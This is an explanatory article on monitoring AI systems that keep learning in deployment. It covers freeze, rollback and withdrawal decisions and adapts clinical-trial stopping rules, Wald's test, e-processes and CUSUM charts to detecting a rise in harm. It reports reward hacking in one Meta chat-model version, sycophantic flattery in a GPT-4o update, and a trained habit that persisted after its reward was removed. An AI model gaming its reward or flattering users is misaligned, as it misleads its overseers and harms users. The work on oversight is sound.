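# Monitoring and Halting AI Systems That Keep Learning While Deployed

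## Systems that learn in use, and the decision to stop them

Developers usually train an AI model, test it, and then release it with its weights fixed. The weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. While they stay fixed, the results of tests done before release still apply to the model people use. Some systems keep changing after release because their operators continue to train them on data from use. A coding assistant can learn from which of its edits programmers keep, and a fleet of robots can learn from the tasks it completes or fails. If such a system was tested last month, the version tested may no longer be in use.

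The operator of a changing system has to measure the harm it does while it learns, and somebody has to decide when the learning should stop. Clinical trials pose a similar problem because they expose patients to a treatment before anyone knows all its harms. Doctors and statisticians have worked for decades on rules for ending trials early. Those rules are an obvious place to start, although most of them assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial.

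### Context, memory and weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of learning after release by where the system stores what it learns. In-context learning lasts for one conversation. Earlier turns remain in the context window, the text a model can take in at once, and affect later answers. Storage-based learning keeps information outside the model, such as in a chatbot's memory feature or an agent's notes to itself, so something from Monday can affect an answer on Friday without any change to the model's weights. Parameter-based learning changes the weights themselves in response to what happens during use. A system can combine all three. The operator can keep separate memory and weights for each user or a single copy that everyone shares.

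Chatbots now commonly use context and memory, but weight changes from use are rarer. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as training adds new ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites this to explain why most language models remain static. It also warns that a safe model that kept learning could drift into unsafe behavior if malicious users fed it bad data or if it accidentally lost its safety training.

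Narrower systems have gone further. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method that updates one shared model with each round of a robot fleet's experience, then sends the model back to the fleet. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model that adjusts its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes their test, in which they gave the model a broken version and had it repair the error.

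Weight updates pose the hardest form of the stopping problem and are the main subject from here on. Although anyone can read and delete a stored note, nobody can yet read a change to billions of weights in that way. Where users share one model, a single update reaches all of them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark results, integration tests, outside sign-offs and reports from red teams (people who try to provoke failures) all refer to one exact set of weights. Each update therefore leaves them out of date. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the burdens of each update. Nightly updates would require 365 rounds a year.

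Its alternative is to leave the weights alone and let the agent learn through an external memory. *RADE* (2026) likewise argues against meeting every demand for learning with new weights. This is sensible where it works, but operators still need to watch for harm, because a memory that no policy governs is what *RADE* calls "uncontrolled persistence".

### One cycle of online learning

In online learning, an operator repeatedly updates a deployed system with data from its own use. Each cycle begins with people using the current version while the operator records what they ask, what the system answers and what they do next. Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up, and some is a by-product of work. *Learning on the Job* mentions whether a customer accepted the proposed solution, whether an employee had to edit a draft before sending it, and whether a document passed its compliance checks.

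Software then converts these signals into a reward, a number meant to be higher for better responses. Training adjusts the weights so that high-reward responses become more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The operator then tests the resulting candidate to see whether it has become worse at anything. If it passes, it goes out to users, and their reactions become the next batch of data. The whole cycle takes about five hours at Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

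Harm can enter most easily through the reward, which is only a proxy for what the operator wants. Training raises the reward whether or not the system gets better at what the operator wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. The system's answers also affect what people ask next, so a fault partly shapes the data that might reveal it.

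Continual fine-tuning is slower. The operator gathers data over weeks, trains a new version in one batch, and decides whether to release it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight of them after the public launch, between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one every five weeks. For each, the team ran a seven-day comparison that typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one.

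Seven of the eight versions increased both the breadth and the depth of people's engagement. Version 12 barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and cut depth by 2.9%. There had been a warning sign in the scores from the reward model, the program that predicts which responses people will prefer. On prompts from user traffic, it rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but on internal prompts it did so only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and afterwards kept the win rate on user-traffic prompts below 65%.

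Engagement is a poor guide to harm, so these results are no evidence that the versions were safe. The timing is still relevant to safety testing. A seven-day test fits easily into five weeks, but a system with a new release every five hours would go through more than thirty versions during the same test, and the result could not be attributed to any one of them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their definition of continual learning because these lack continuous, autonomous adaptation. The distinction is less sharp when deciding when to stop a system. Continual learning and training for a new release can both use real users' reactions, and both replace one version with another, but they differ in how long people have to examine the system between versions.

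### An assistant that learns every night

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 interactions a day. Its operator updates it every night, and all users share the same version. Reviewers grade a random sample of 100 interactions a day against a written definition of harm. The harm rate is the share of all interactions that meet the definition. The operator accepts a rate of 1%, or 10,000 harmful interactions a day, and regards 2% as unacceptable. If an update pushes the rate to 2%, each day of detection delay, the time between the rise and the alarm, adds 10,000 harmful interactions beyond the accepted level.

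The example makes three assumptions that favor the operator: the reviewers make no mistakes, they remain this accurate as the assistant changes, and their definition covers the harm that actually occurs. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the second assumption holds for automatic monitors, because a monitor calibrated on the released version may miss failures that appear only later.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked flattery, so a larger sample would not have helped.

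### Four responses to a rise in harm

An operator who suspects that the harm rate has risen has four main options. It can let the system keep learning and monitor it more closely, for example by grading more interactions. It can freeze the system, which stops further learning while the current version stays in use. It can roll back, replacing the current version with an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Or it can withdraw the system. Independent monitoring boards advise on a similar choice in clinical trials. The table shows the consequences of each option for the imaginary assistant at a harm rate of 2%.

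| Response | Version in use | Additional harms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with closer watching | The newest | 10,000, until a later update raises or lowers the rate |
| Freeze | The current one | 10,000 |
| Rollback | An earlier checkpoint | None, if the checkpoint's rate is still 1% |
| Withdrawal | None | None from the assistant, but 1,000,000 requests a day go unanswered |

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to soften the behavior. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. Even a quick decision therefore leaves some delay, and the imaginary assistant would cause another 10,000 harms during a day-long rollback. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building circuit-breakers in advance that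 pause or roll back learning when monitors can no longer predict how the system's behavior will change.

Freezing a model prevents further bad updates but does not undo earlier ones, so any harmful habit that training has already put into the weights will remain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of how a trained habit can outlast its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to answers given without it.

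OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in the version then in use. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. The goblins reappeared in that model, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. Switching off a feature can therefore remove much of a habit that depends on it, but removing the reward doesn't change weights that were already trained with it.

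A rollback removes what the system learned from a bad update, including any corrections. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) distinguishes positive flips, where the old model was wrong and the new one is right, from negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong. Updates commonly produce both. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in the worst combinations of update and task, and more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better overall. There is also no dependable way to predict which answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available while a model runs and found none that works universally.

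Restoring the old version removes the harms an update introduced but brings back the ones it prevented. Suppose the nightly update prevented 4,000 of the 10,000 daily harms and introduced 14,000 new ones, for a total of 20,000. A rollback stops the 14,000 and brings back the 4,000, so the total falls by 10,000 a day. But the restored harms may affect different people, and if the update had fixed a security hole, attackers may have learned of it in the meantime.

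Restoring the weights also does not change the reward, the logs or any stored memories. An operator who resumes training on the faulty version's conversations may teach the model the same fault again. After the GPT-4o rollback, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for the underlying tendency to flatter.

### False alarms and missed harm

Choosing among these responses requires judging whether the harm rate has risen, and a sample can mislead in either direction. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until there is strong enough evidence against it. For the assistant, the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is no higher than 1%. A false alarm occurs when the test signals harm even though the null hypothesis is true. A missed harm occurs when the rate has risen to 2% and the test gives no signal. The test's power is the probability that it gives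 a signal when the rate has risen to 2%.

One day's sample of 100 contains on average one harm at the accepted rate and two at the unacceptable rate, so it gives very little evidence of which rate applies. If the operator sounds the alarm at four or more harms, the false alarm rate is 1.8% and the power is only 14%. Lowering the threshold to three raises the power to 32%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 8%.

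A day without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe. The operator could instead require evidence of safety, taking "the harm rate is 2% or more" as the null hypothesis and keeping an update only if the data reject it. At the 5% significance level, 100 interactions could never be enough to reject it, because a system with a true rate of 2% would still produce no harm in 13% of such samples. With small samples, the choice of null hypothesis can determine in advance whether an update stays.

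The rate may also rise for reasons unrelated to the update, such as an influx of harder questions. A randomized trial deals with this problem by assigning people to treatments at random, which makes the groups similar on average. If their results then differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment is probably the cause.

Software companies call the same design an A/B test. A continuing A/B test keeps a holdout, a group of users who stay on a fixed earlier version (the reference version). *CARE* (2026) describes something close to this for a customer-service agent that went through five rounds of retraining while the incumbent model, GPT-5.4, served other users over the same periods. Such a comparison guards against changes that affect both groups alike, but it does not by itself isolate the effect of the new weights. Engineers in that deployment also changed the software around the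 model between versions, so a version's raw score could reflect either.

More data would increase the test's power. Over ten days the reviewers grade 1,000 interactions, and an alarm at 16 or more harms has a false alarm rate just under 5% and a power of about 85%. If the rate was 2% throughout, the system would have caused 100,000 additional harms in those ten days. Grading 1,000 interactions on the first day would have given the same power after 10,000 additional harms, so extra reviewers may be worth the expense.

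The ten-day test also pools results from ten different versions of the system. If the harm began with the sixth version, five days of acceptable results dilute the evidence from the other five. The operator also sees the count every morning, and a rule that allows stopping on any of the ten mornings has a different false alarm rate from one that waits for the tenth.

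## Theory: testing for harm at a planned number of looks

An operator who can stop a system on any of ten mornings has ten chances of a false alarm. Each inspection of the accumulated data at which stopping is possible is called a look, or an interim analysis in clinical trials. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated looks affect the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher compares two equally good treatments and tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each new batch of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% with one look, 8% with two, 14% with five and 19% with ten, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). The chance is 37% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000, and with endless looks a false alarm is certain.

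Ten unrelated tests would have a higher chance of a false alarm, 40%. The morning looks' errors tend to coincide because the tenth morning's data include everything from the first nine. Even so, an operator who tested the assistant's accumulated data every morning for a year would have between a 37% and 53% chance of a false alarm. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a look at each update would mean about 1,750 looks a year.

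The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look. For ten looks, Pocock's correction lowers the significance threshold at each look from 5% to about 1%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, tests this correction on 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect. The uncorrected rule gave false alarms in 19% of the trials, and the corrected rule in 5%.

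### Wald's test

An older method has no fixed number of looks and allows a decision after every observation. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War. According to his account, quoted in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, the American authorities kept it secret because they thought it too useful to let the enemy have. He published it after the fighting in Europe ended, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

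The test compares two specific harm rates, which for the imaginary assistant are 1% and 2%. The operator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 2%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. A harm is twice as probable under the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio. A harmless case is slightly less probable (0.98 against 0.99), so it shrinks the ratio by about 1%. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns multiplication into addition, so each harm adds 0.693 to the total and each harmless case subtracts 0.0102. The operator sounds the alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, accepts the 1% rate if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise grades another case.

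The limits follow from the error rates the operator will tolerate. Let α be the false alarm rate, β the probability of missing a real harm, and A the upper limit on the ratio. Every sequence of results that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable at 2% as at 1%. The chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of these sequences, so the chance at 2%, which is 1 − β, must be at least A times the chance at 1%, which is α. A can therefore be no more than (1 − β)/α. By the same argument for sequences that end in acceptance, the lower limit can be no less than β/(1 − α).

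Wald used these two values as the limits. For a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a harm, the limits are 18 and 0.105, with logarithms of 2.89 and −2.25. The error rates are approximate because a harm usually pushes the total slightly past the limit, but the actual false alarm rate cannot exceed 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

In practice the operator can simply count harms:

| Cases graded | Alarm at | Accept 1% at |
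|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 or more harms | Not yet possible |
| 300 | 9 or more | 1 or none |
| 600 | 13 or more | 5 or fewer |

The quickest alarm takes five harms in a row, and the quickest acceptance takes 222 harmless cases in a row. *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, a table of such tests from the University of York, gives the average number of cases needed for a decision as 607 if the true rate is 2% and 639 if it is 1%. A single test with the same error rates would need roughly 1,200 cases. At 100 graded cases a day, the assistant's operator would wait about six days for a decision. In that time, the system would go through six updates and cause about 60,000 harms beyond the accepted level.

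Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, but only when the true rate is one of the two that the test compares. When the true rate is between those two, the test takes longer, averaging 925 cases at a true rate of about 1.4%. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* describes a variant, the 2-SPRT, that needs fewer cases in that range.

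Trialists have seldom used Wald's test, and Pocock gave practical reasons. A tumor can take months to respond, results arrive late from many hospitals, and nobody has time to watch the data constantly. He knew of no cancer trial that had carried out a formal sequential design successfully. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests another possible reason, that the test never ends if the true effect lies between the two claims. This is less convincing because it overstates the problem. Even at the worst rate, the test takes 925 cases on average, although a single run can take much longer.

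Most of those obstacles are much smaller for an AI system whose conversations reviewers can grade the same day, but they remain for harms that take months to appear, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. One medical use of the test would suit AI operators. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* works through a hypothetical trial in which reports of a serious side effect are mounting and the next board meeting is months away. The sponsor uses Wald's test to decide whether to call the board early, so a false alarm leads only to an early meeting.

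### Boundaries for five looks

In the 1970s, statisticians developed designs for boards that meet only a few times. At each look, the board measures the observed difference in standard errors (the z-statistic) and compares it with a stopping boundary fixed in advance. The table gives three well-known sets of boundaries for five equally spaced looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, counting differences in either direction. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real difference.

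| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.0158) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.0158) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.63 (0.0085) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.28 (0.0228) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.04 (0.0417) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls, with a value of 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. Haybittle and Peto's boundary is very high, at 3.29, for every look except the last, which uses the ordinary threshold. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate only approximately at 5%. Some versions use 3 or 3.5 instead.

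Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, applied two of these rules to a finished breast cancer trial that had run for ten years, assuming three looks. After four years, 22 of 140 patients on tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 34 of 126 without it (p = 0.0114). Pocock's rule would have stopped the trial then, while O'Brien and Fleming's would have stopped it in the seventh year, when the p-value was 0.0001.

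Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but lowers a trial's power. In Skovlund's simulations with five looks, it cut power from 80% to 72% unless the trial could enroll about 20% more patients, while O'Brien and Fleming's rule had almost no effect. Under Pocock's rule, a trial can also end with a p-value of 0.03 that isn't significant but would have been if nobody had looked earlier. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, also advise caution at the start of a trial because early patients may differ from later ones and there are few events to count.

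Z-boundaries are especially unreliable for rare harms, because they assume a bell-shaped distribution, which small counts don't follow closely. Suppose the assistant's operator plans five looks at 200 cases each and wants a 5% false alarm rate for increases in harm only, which makes Pocock's boundary 2.12. Five harms in the first 200 cases give a z of 2.13, enough for an alarm. But at a true rate of 1%, five or more harms occur 5.2% of the time, so the first look alone would exceed the 5% planned for all five. An exact calculation puts the threshold at six harms, and six or more occur 1.6% of the time.

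The harm rate measured at an early alarm also tends to be too high, because a chance excess of harm helps to trigger the alarm. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with ten looks at a treatment whose true effect is 0.35. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. An operator choosing between a rollback and withdrawal should therefore treat the harm rate that triggered the alarm as a likely overestimate.

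### Spending the false alarm rate

All three sets of boundaries assume that the board knows how many looks it will take and when. In practice meetings move. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, treated the false alarm rate as a budget instead. The board chooses an alpha-spending function, α(t), which fixes how much of the budget it may have used once a fraction t of the planned data is in. The function starts at zero and reaches the full α when t = 1. Two common choices approximate the older boundaries:

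- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, z is 1.96 for a 5% budget, and e is about 2.718. Halfway through the data, the Pocock type has spent 62% of the budget and the O'Brien-Fleming type about 11%.

*Sequential Analysis* gives an example in which a study plans 198 participants and three equally spaced looks, but the researchers cannot take the first look until 76 participants are in. That is 38.4% of the planned data instead of 33.3%. The second look stays at two-thirds. The formulas then give these amounts:

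| Share of data | Pocock type: spent so far | Spent at this look | O'Brien-Fleming type: spent so far | Spent at this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.4% | 2.53% | 2.53% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 66.7% | 3.82% | 1.28% | 1.64% | 1.48% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 1.18% | 5.00% | 3.36% |

With the Pocock type, the p-value threshold at the first look is the amount spent, 0.0253. At the second look it is 0.0204, higher than the 0.0128 of new spending, because many of the false results that would cross the boundary then would already have crossed it at the first look. Standard software finds that threshold by numerical integration. The final threshold is 0.0216. The board can calculate each threshold without knowing the dates of its later looks, but the budget is sound only if the results don't influence when the board looks.

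That condition matters to an operator who starts checking more often when the numbers worsen. DeMets and Lan report that looking more than twice as often in response to a strong trend has little effect with the usual functions, though someone determined to abuse the method could double the false alarm rate.

### Laxer boundaries for harm

Stopping a trial for benefit implies that doctors elsewhere should use the treatment, so it needs strong proof. Stopping for harm protects the people in the trial, and Lan and DeMets recommend asymmetric boundaries, which require less evidence of harm than of benefit, because nobody is interested in proving a new treatment harmful. *Eating, Sleeping, Consoling for Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal (ESC-NOW)*, a trial of care for newborns withdrawing from opioids, planned a "comparatively liberal" Pocock-type boundary for harms such as seizures, with a p-value threshold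 of 0.0179 at each of four tests. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold at the first of four equally spaced looks is 0.00004, so if a board used it for harm, many participants could be injured before the results crossed the boundary.

Practice varies. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a protocol for a cardiac arrest trial, tests for harm once, after 450 patients, at a threshold of 0.0005. A strict rule is easier to defend where wrongly abandoning a treatment could lead to deaths. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, want trial protocols to discuss openly how much weight to give benefits and hazards.

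If the imaginary assistant's operator accepts a 20% false alarm rate in Wald's test instead of 5%, the upper limit falls from 2.89 to 1.50, and the average wait at a 2% harm rate falls from about 600 cases to about 300. Each time the danger is real, the alarm comes three days sooner, which prevents 30,000 harms. The higher false alarm rate is worthwhile if a false alarm means a few days without new learning, but less so if it means a rollback or a withdrawal.

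A trial can also stop for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit. The usual measure of futility is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant benefit, given the results so far. To calculate it, the statistician has to assume an effect for the remaining patients. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* lists three common assumptions: the effect the planners hoped for, the effect observed so far, and an effect between the two.

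*Interim analysis incorporating short‐ and long‐term binary endpoints* calculates conditional power for a trial designed for 85% power that has half its data and a z-statistic of 0.3. The first half's contribution to the final z is 0.3 times the square root of the fraction of data collected, or 0.3 × √0.5 = 0.21. At 85% power, the planned effect would produce an average final z of about 3.00, so the second half should add 1.50, for an expected total of 1.71. Conditional power is then 1 − Φ((1.96 − 1.71)/√0.5), or 36%. If the second half is instead expected to add the same amount as the first, the expected total is 0.42 and conditional power is 1.5%.

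The assumption can therefore decide whether a trial stops. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* tries stopping thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% and assumes the planned effect, the assumption that makes early stopping least likely. On that assumption, the trial above would continue under the 20% threshold and stop under the 40% and 60% thresholds. Boards can also treat a futility boundary as advice. Ignoring it does not raise the false alarm rate if the designers made it non-binding, as a protocol quoted in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains.

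An AI operator could also use conditional power to end an online learning experiment that exposes users to risk without improving anything. But both of the main assumptions treat the effect as constant for the rest of the trial, and further learning is meant to change it. Conditional power would be more useful for comparing two frozen versions.

### A deployment with no planned end

With alpha-spending, a board does not have to fix its looks in advance, but it must still plan the total amount of data, because t is a fraction of that total. A trial can use its target number of patients or deaths, but the total is hard to plan for a deployed assistant, which may run for three months or ten years.

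The operator could choose an artificial horizon, such as one year, or 36,500 graded cases. After ten days t would be 2.7%, and the Pocock type would have released 0.23% of probability from its 5% budget. A first look then would need 21 harms in 1,000 cases for an alarm. At a 2% harm rate, that would happen about 44% of the time, whereas a ten-day test that uses the whole 5% at once would raise an alarm about 85% of the time. The O'Brien-Fleming type would have released almost nothing by then, and an alarm would take more than 60 harms, when a 2% rate produces 20 on average. Even after six months it would have released less than 0.6%. At the end of the year the budget would be used up, but the assistant might still be updating every night.

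A constant high threshold doesn't solve this either. The stroke trial protocol *MR CLEAN-LATE, a multicenter randomized clinical trial of endovascular treatment* suggests that stopping may require a difference of at least three standard deviations, with the advantage that the number of looks then matters little. That is reasonable for a trial with few looks. But Lan and DeMets note that if data keep coming, chance alone will eventually push the z-statistic across any fixed boundary.

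*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) proposes a method for A/B tests with no set limit on their running time. It requires significance at several looks instead of one, which allows a less strict threshold at each. The reasoning is easiest to see with a fixed number of looks. With ten looks at a 2.5% threshold, chance alone produces an average of 0.25 significant results, so the probability of five or more is at most 5%. A rule that stops at the first significant result would need a threshold of about 1% to keep the same 5% limit. The drawback for harm monitoring is that the harm continues during the wait for repeated confirmation.

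Nightly updates cause a separate difficulty because the data come from many versions, but part of Wald's guarantee still holds. If every version has a harm rate of 1% or less, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5.6%, however the versions differ and however long the test runs. E-processes, running measures of evidence designed for unlimited looks, generalize this property.

The test takes longer to detect a change for the worse when the system has a good record. Suppose five good versions precede a bad one. Their 500 cases lower the running total to −1.56 on average, and after the harm rate jumps to 2%, the total has to climb from there to 2.89. That takes about 1,140 cases, or more than eleven days instead of six.

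One policy is to restart the test at every update with a fresh 5% budget. The alternative is to spread a single 5% budget over the system's whole life, which never runs out if the shares shrink fast enough. For instance, update k could receive 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first update then gets 2.5%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.045%, and the shares add up to 5% over an endless series. The table shows both policies applied to the assistant, with each version tested on its own 100 graded cases.

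| Update | Restarted budget: harms needed for an alarm | Chance of catching a 2% rate | Lifetime budget: harms needed for an alarm | Chance of catching a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 14% | 4 | 14% |
| 10th | 4 | 14% | 7 | 0.4% |
| 365th | 4 | 14% | 10 | 0.003% |

The lifetime budget limits false alarms, but it eventually leaves the test nearly unable to detect harm. The operator would need far more evidence to stop the 365th update than the first, though there is no reason to expect it to be safer. Restarting avoids this but produces six or seven false alarms a year even if no update ever does harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Six needless one-day freezes are a nuisance, but after six needless withdrawals the operator would probably stop believing the alarm.

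Restarting is the better policy when the response is quick and reversible. With 100 cases per version, it mainly catches large failures. It would detect a jump to a 5% harm rate 74% of the time on the first day, and a jump to 10% about 99% of the time. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% requires pooling data over several versions, so the operator needs a second, slower test alongside the nightly one. That test should use a fixed standard, either the accepted 1% or a reference version. If each version only has to match its predecessor, a long series of small declines can pass every test. The same problem affects error budgets for approving updates before release.

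## Theory: testing for harm with no planned end

The slower test that pools data from many updates has no planned end, because nobody knows how long the assistant will stay in use. Wald's likelihood ratio test can run indefinitely if the operator removes its lower limit, so that it never accepts the 1% harm rate and stops only for an alarm. To keep the false alarm rate at 5% over the assistant's whole life, the operator sounds the alarm when the ratio reaches 20.

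### A bet against safety

The easiest way to see why 20 is enough is to treat the ratio as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every graded case, at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were 1%. A harm doubles the money, and a harmless case multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the harm rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99), which equals 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. At any lower harm rate, the gambler loses money on average.

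Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $20, and let p be the chance of ever getting there. The plan pays at least $20 × p on average. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so $20 × p cannot exceed the original $1, and p cannot exceed 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939). *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives its usual form as a stopping rule, which rejects the null hypothesis when the process reaches 1/α and has a false alarm rate of at most α.

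The likelihood ratio is one example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, whenever the observer decides to stop. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the theory. Because the test remains valid even if an AI operator looks at the evidence after every case, the operator may check more often when results worsen. With alpha-spending, the operator would have to divide the allowed probability of a false alarm among the looks.

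At a 2% harm rate, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.0039 per case on average and has to reach 3.00. That would take about 770 cases if the ratio landed exactly on 20, but the last harm usually carries it past 20, so the alarm takes nearer 830. This overshoot also lowers the actual false alarm rate to about 4%. With 100 graded cases a day, the alarm comes after about eight days, with about 80,000 harms beyond the accepted level by then.

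The gambler also has to choose a suitable harm rate to bet on. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave the measure powerless even when the null hypothesis is false. If the operator bets on a harm rate of 10%, each harm multiplies the ratio by 10, but each harmless case shrinks it by 9%. At a true rate of 2%, the harmless cases outweigh the harms, and the ratio heads towards zero even though the assistant causes harm at twice the accepted rate. The operator can hedge by putting half the money on 2% and half on 10%, because an average of two e-processes is also an e-process. If only the 2% bet grows, it has to reach 40 instead of 20, which takes about 180 more cases.

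An operator may want an estimate of the harm rate as well as an alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. One way to build it is to run an e-process against every possible harm rate and keep the rates whose e-process has never reached 20. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. If reviewers have found 20 harms in 1,000 cases, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A simple confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all harm rates gives about 0.7% to 4.2%, which still includes the accepted 1%. On the same data, the likelihood ratio aimed at 2% would be about 50, well above the alarm threshold.

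### Page's CUSUM

A good record makes the e-process slower to raise an alarm, as it does Wald's test. After 30 days at exactly 1%, the gambler typically has only a ten-thousandth of the money left. If the harm rate then jumps to 2%, the ratio takes about 3,200 more cases to reach 20, so the alarm comes a month late.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, published in 1954, solves this by never letting the gambler's money fall below $1. The operator adds up the same logarithms as before but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so earlier good performance can't offset later harm. With the alarm still at 20, a jump to 2% takes about 580 cases to detect, however long the system performed well beforehand.

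The drawback is that the chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so statisticians describe a CUSUM by its average run length, the average time to a false alarm, rather than by a false alarm rate over its whole life. At a harm rate of 1%, the chart in the example raises a false alarm about every 6,700 cases, or a little over two months. To get only one a year, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 95, which would lengthen the detection delay to almost 1,000 cases.

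| Test, with 100 graded cases a day | False alarms at a 1% harm rate | Delay if harm is 2% from the start | Delay after 30 good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, alarm at 20 | 4% chance of ever having one | 8 days | 32 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 20 | One every two months | 6 days | 6 days or less |
| CUSUM, alarm at 95 | One a year | 10 days | 10 days or less |

For a system that updates every night, the CUSUM is usually the better choice. The harm will probably begin partway through the run, and the operator doesn't need a guarantee that holds indefinitely if a false alarm freezes learning for only a few days. An e-process suits decisions that the operator can make only once, such as a permanent withdrawal.

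A CUSUM of this kind is equivalent to starting a new likelihood ratio test at every case and raising an alarm when any test reaches 20. A 1971 theorem by Gary Lorden guarantees an average of at least 1/α cases before a false alarm. For α = 5% that is only 20 cases, far below the 6,700 in the example, so an operator who relied on the theorem alone would set the threshold much too high. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the guarantee to data whose distribution is not known exactly and whose cases need not be independent and identically distributed.

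### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

The likelihood ratio works because each case is either harmful or harmless, but operators often measure something less simple, such as a score between 0 and 1. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a test for such measurements. The test uses a sample from before release to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's risk, which is its average loss. As new cases arrive, it computes a confidence sequence for the average loss in use. It raises an alarm when the lower end of that sequence exceeds the pre-release bound by more than a tolerance fixed in advance.

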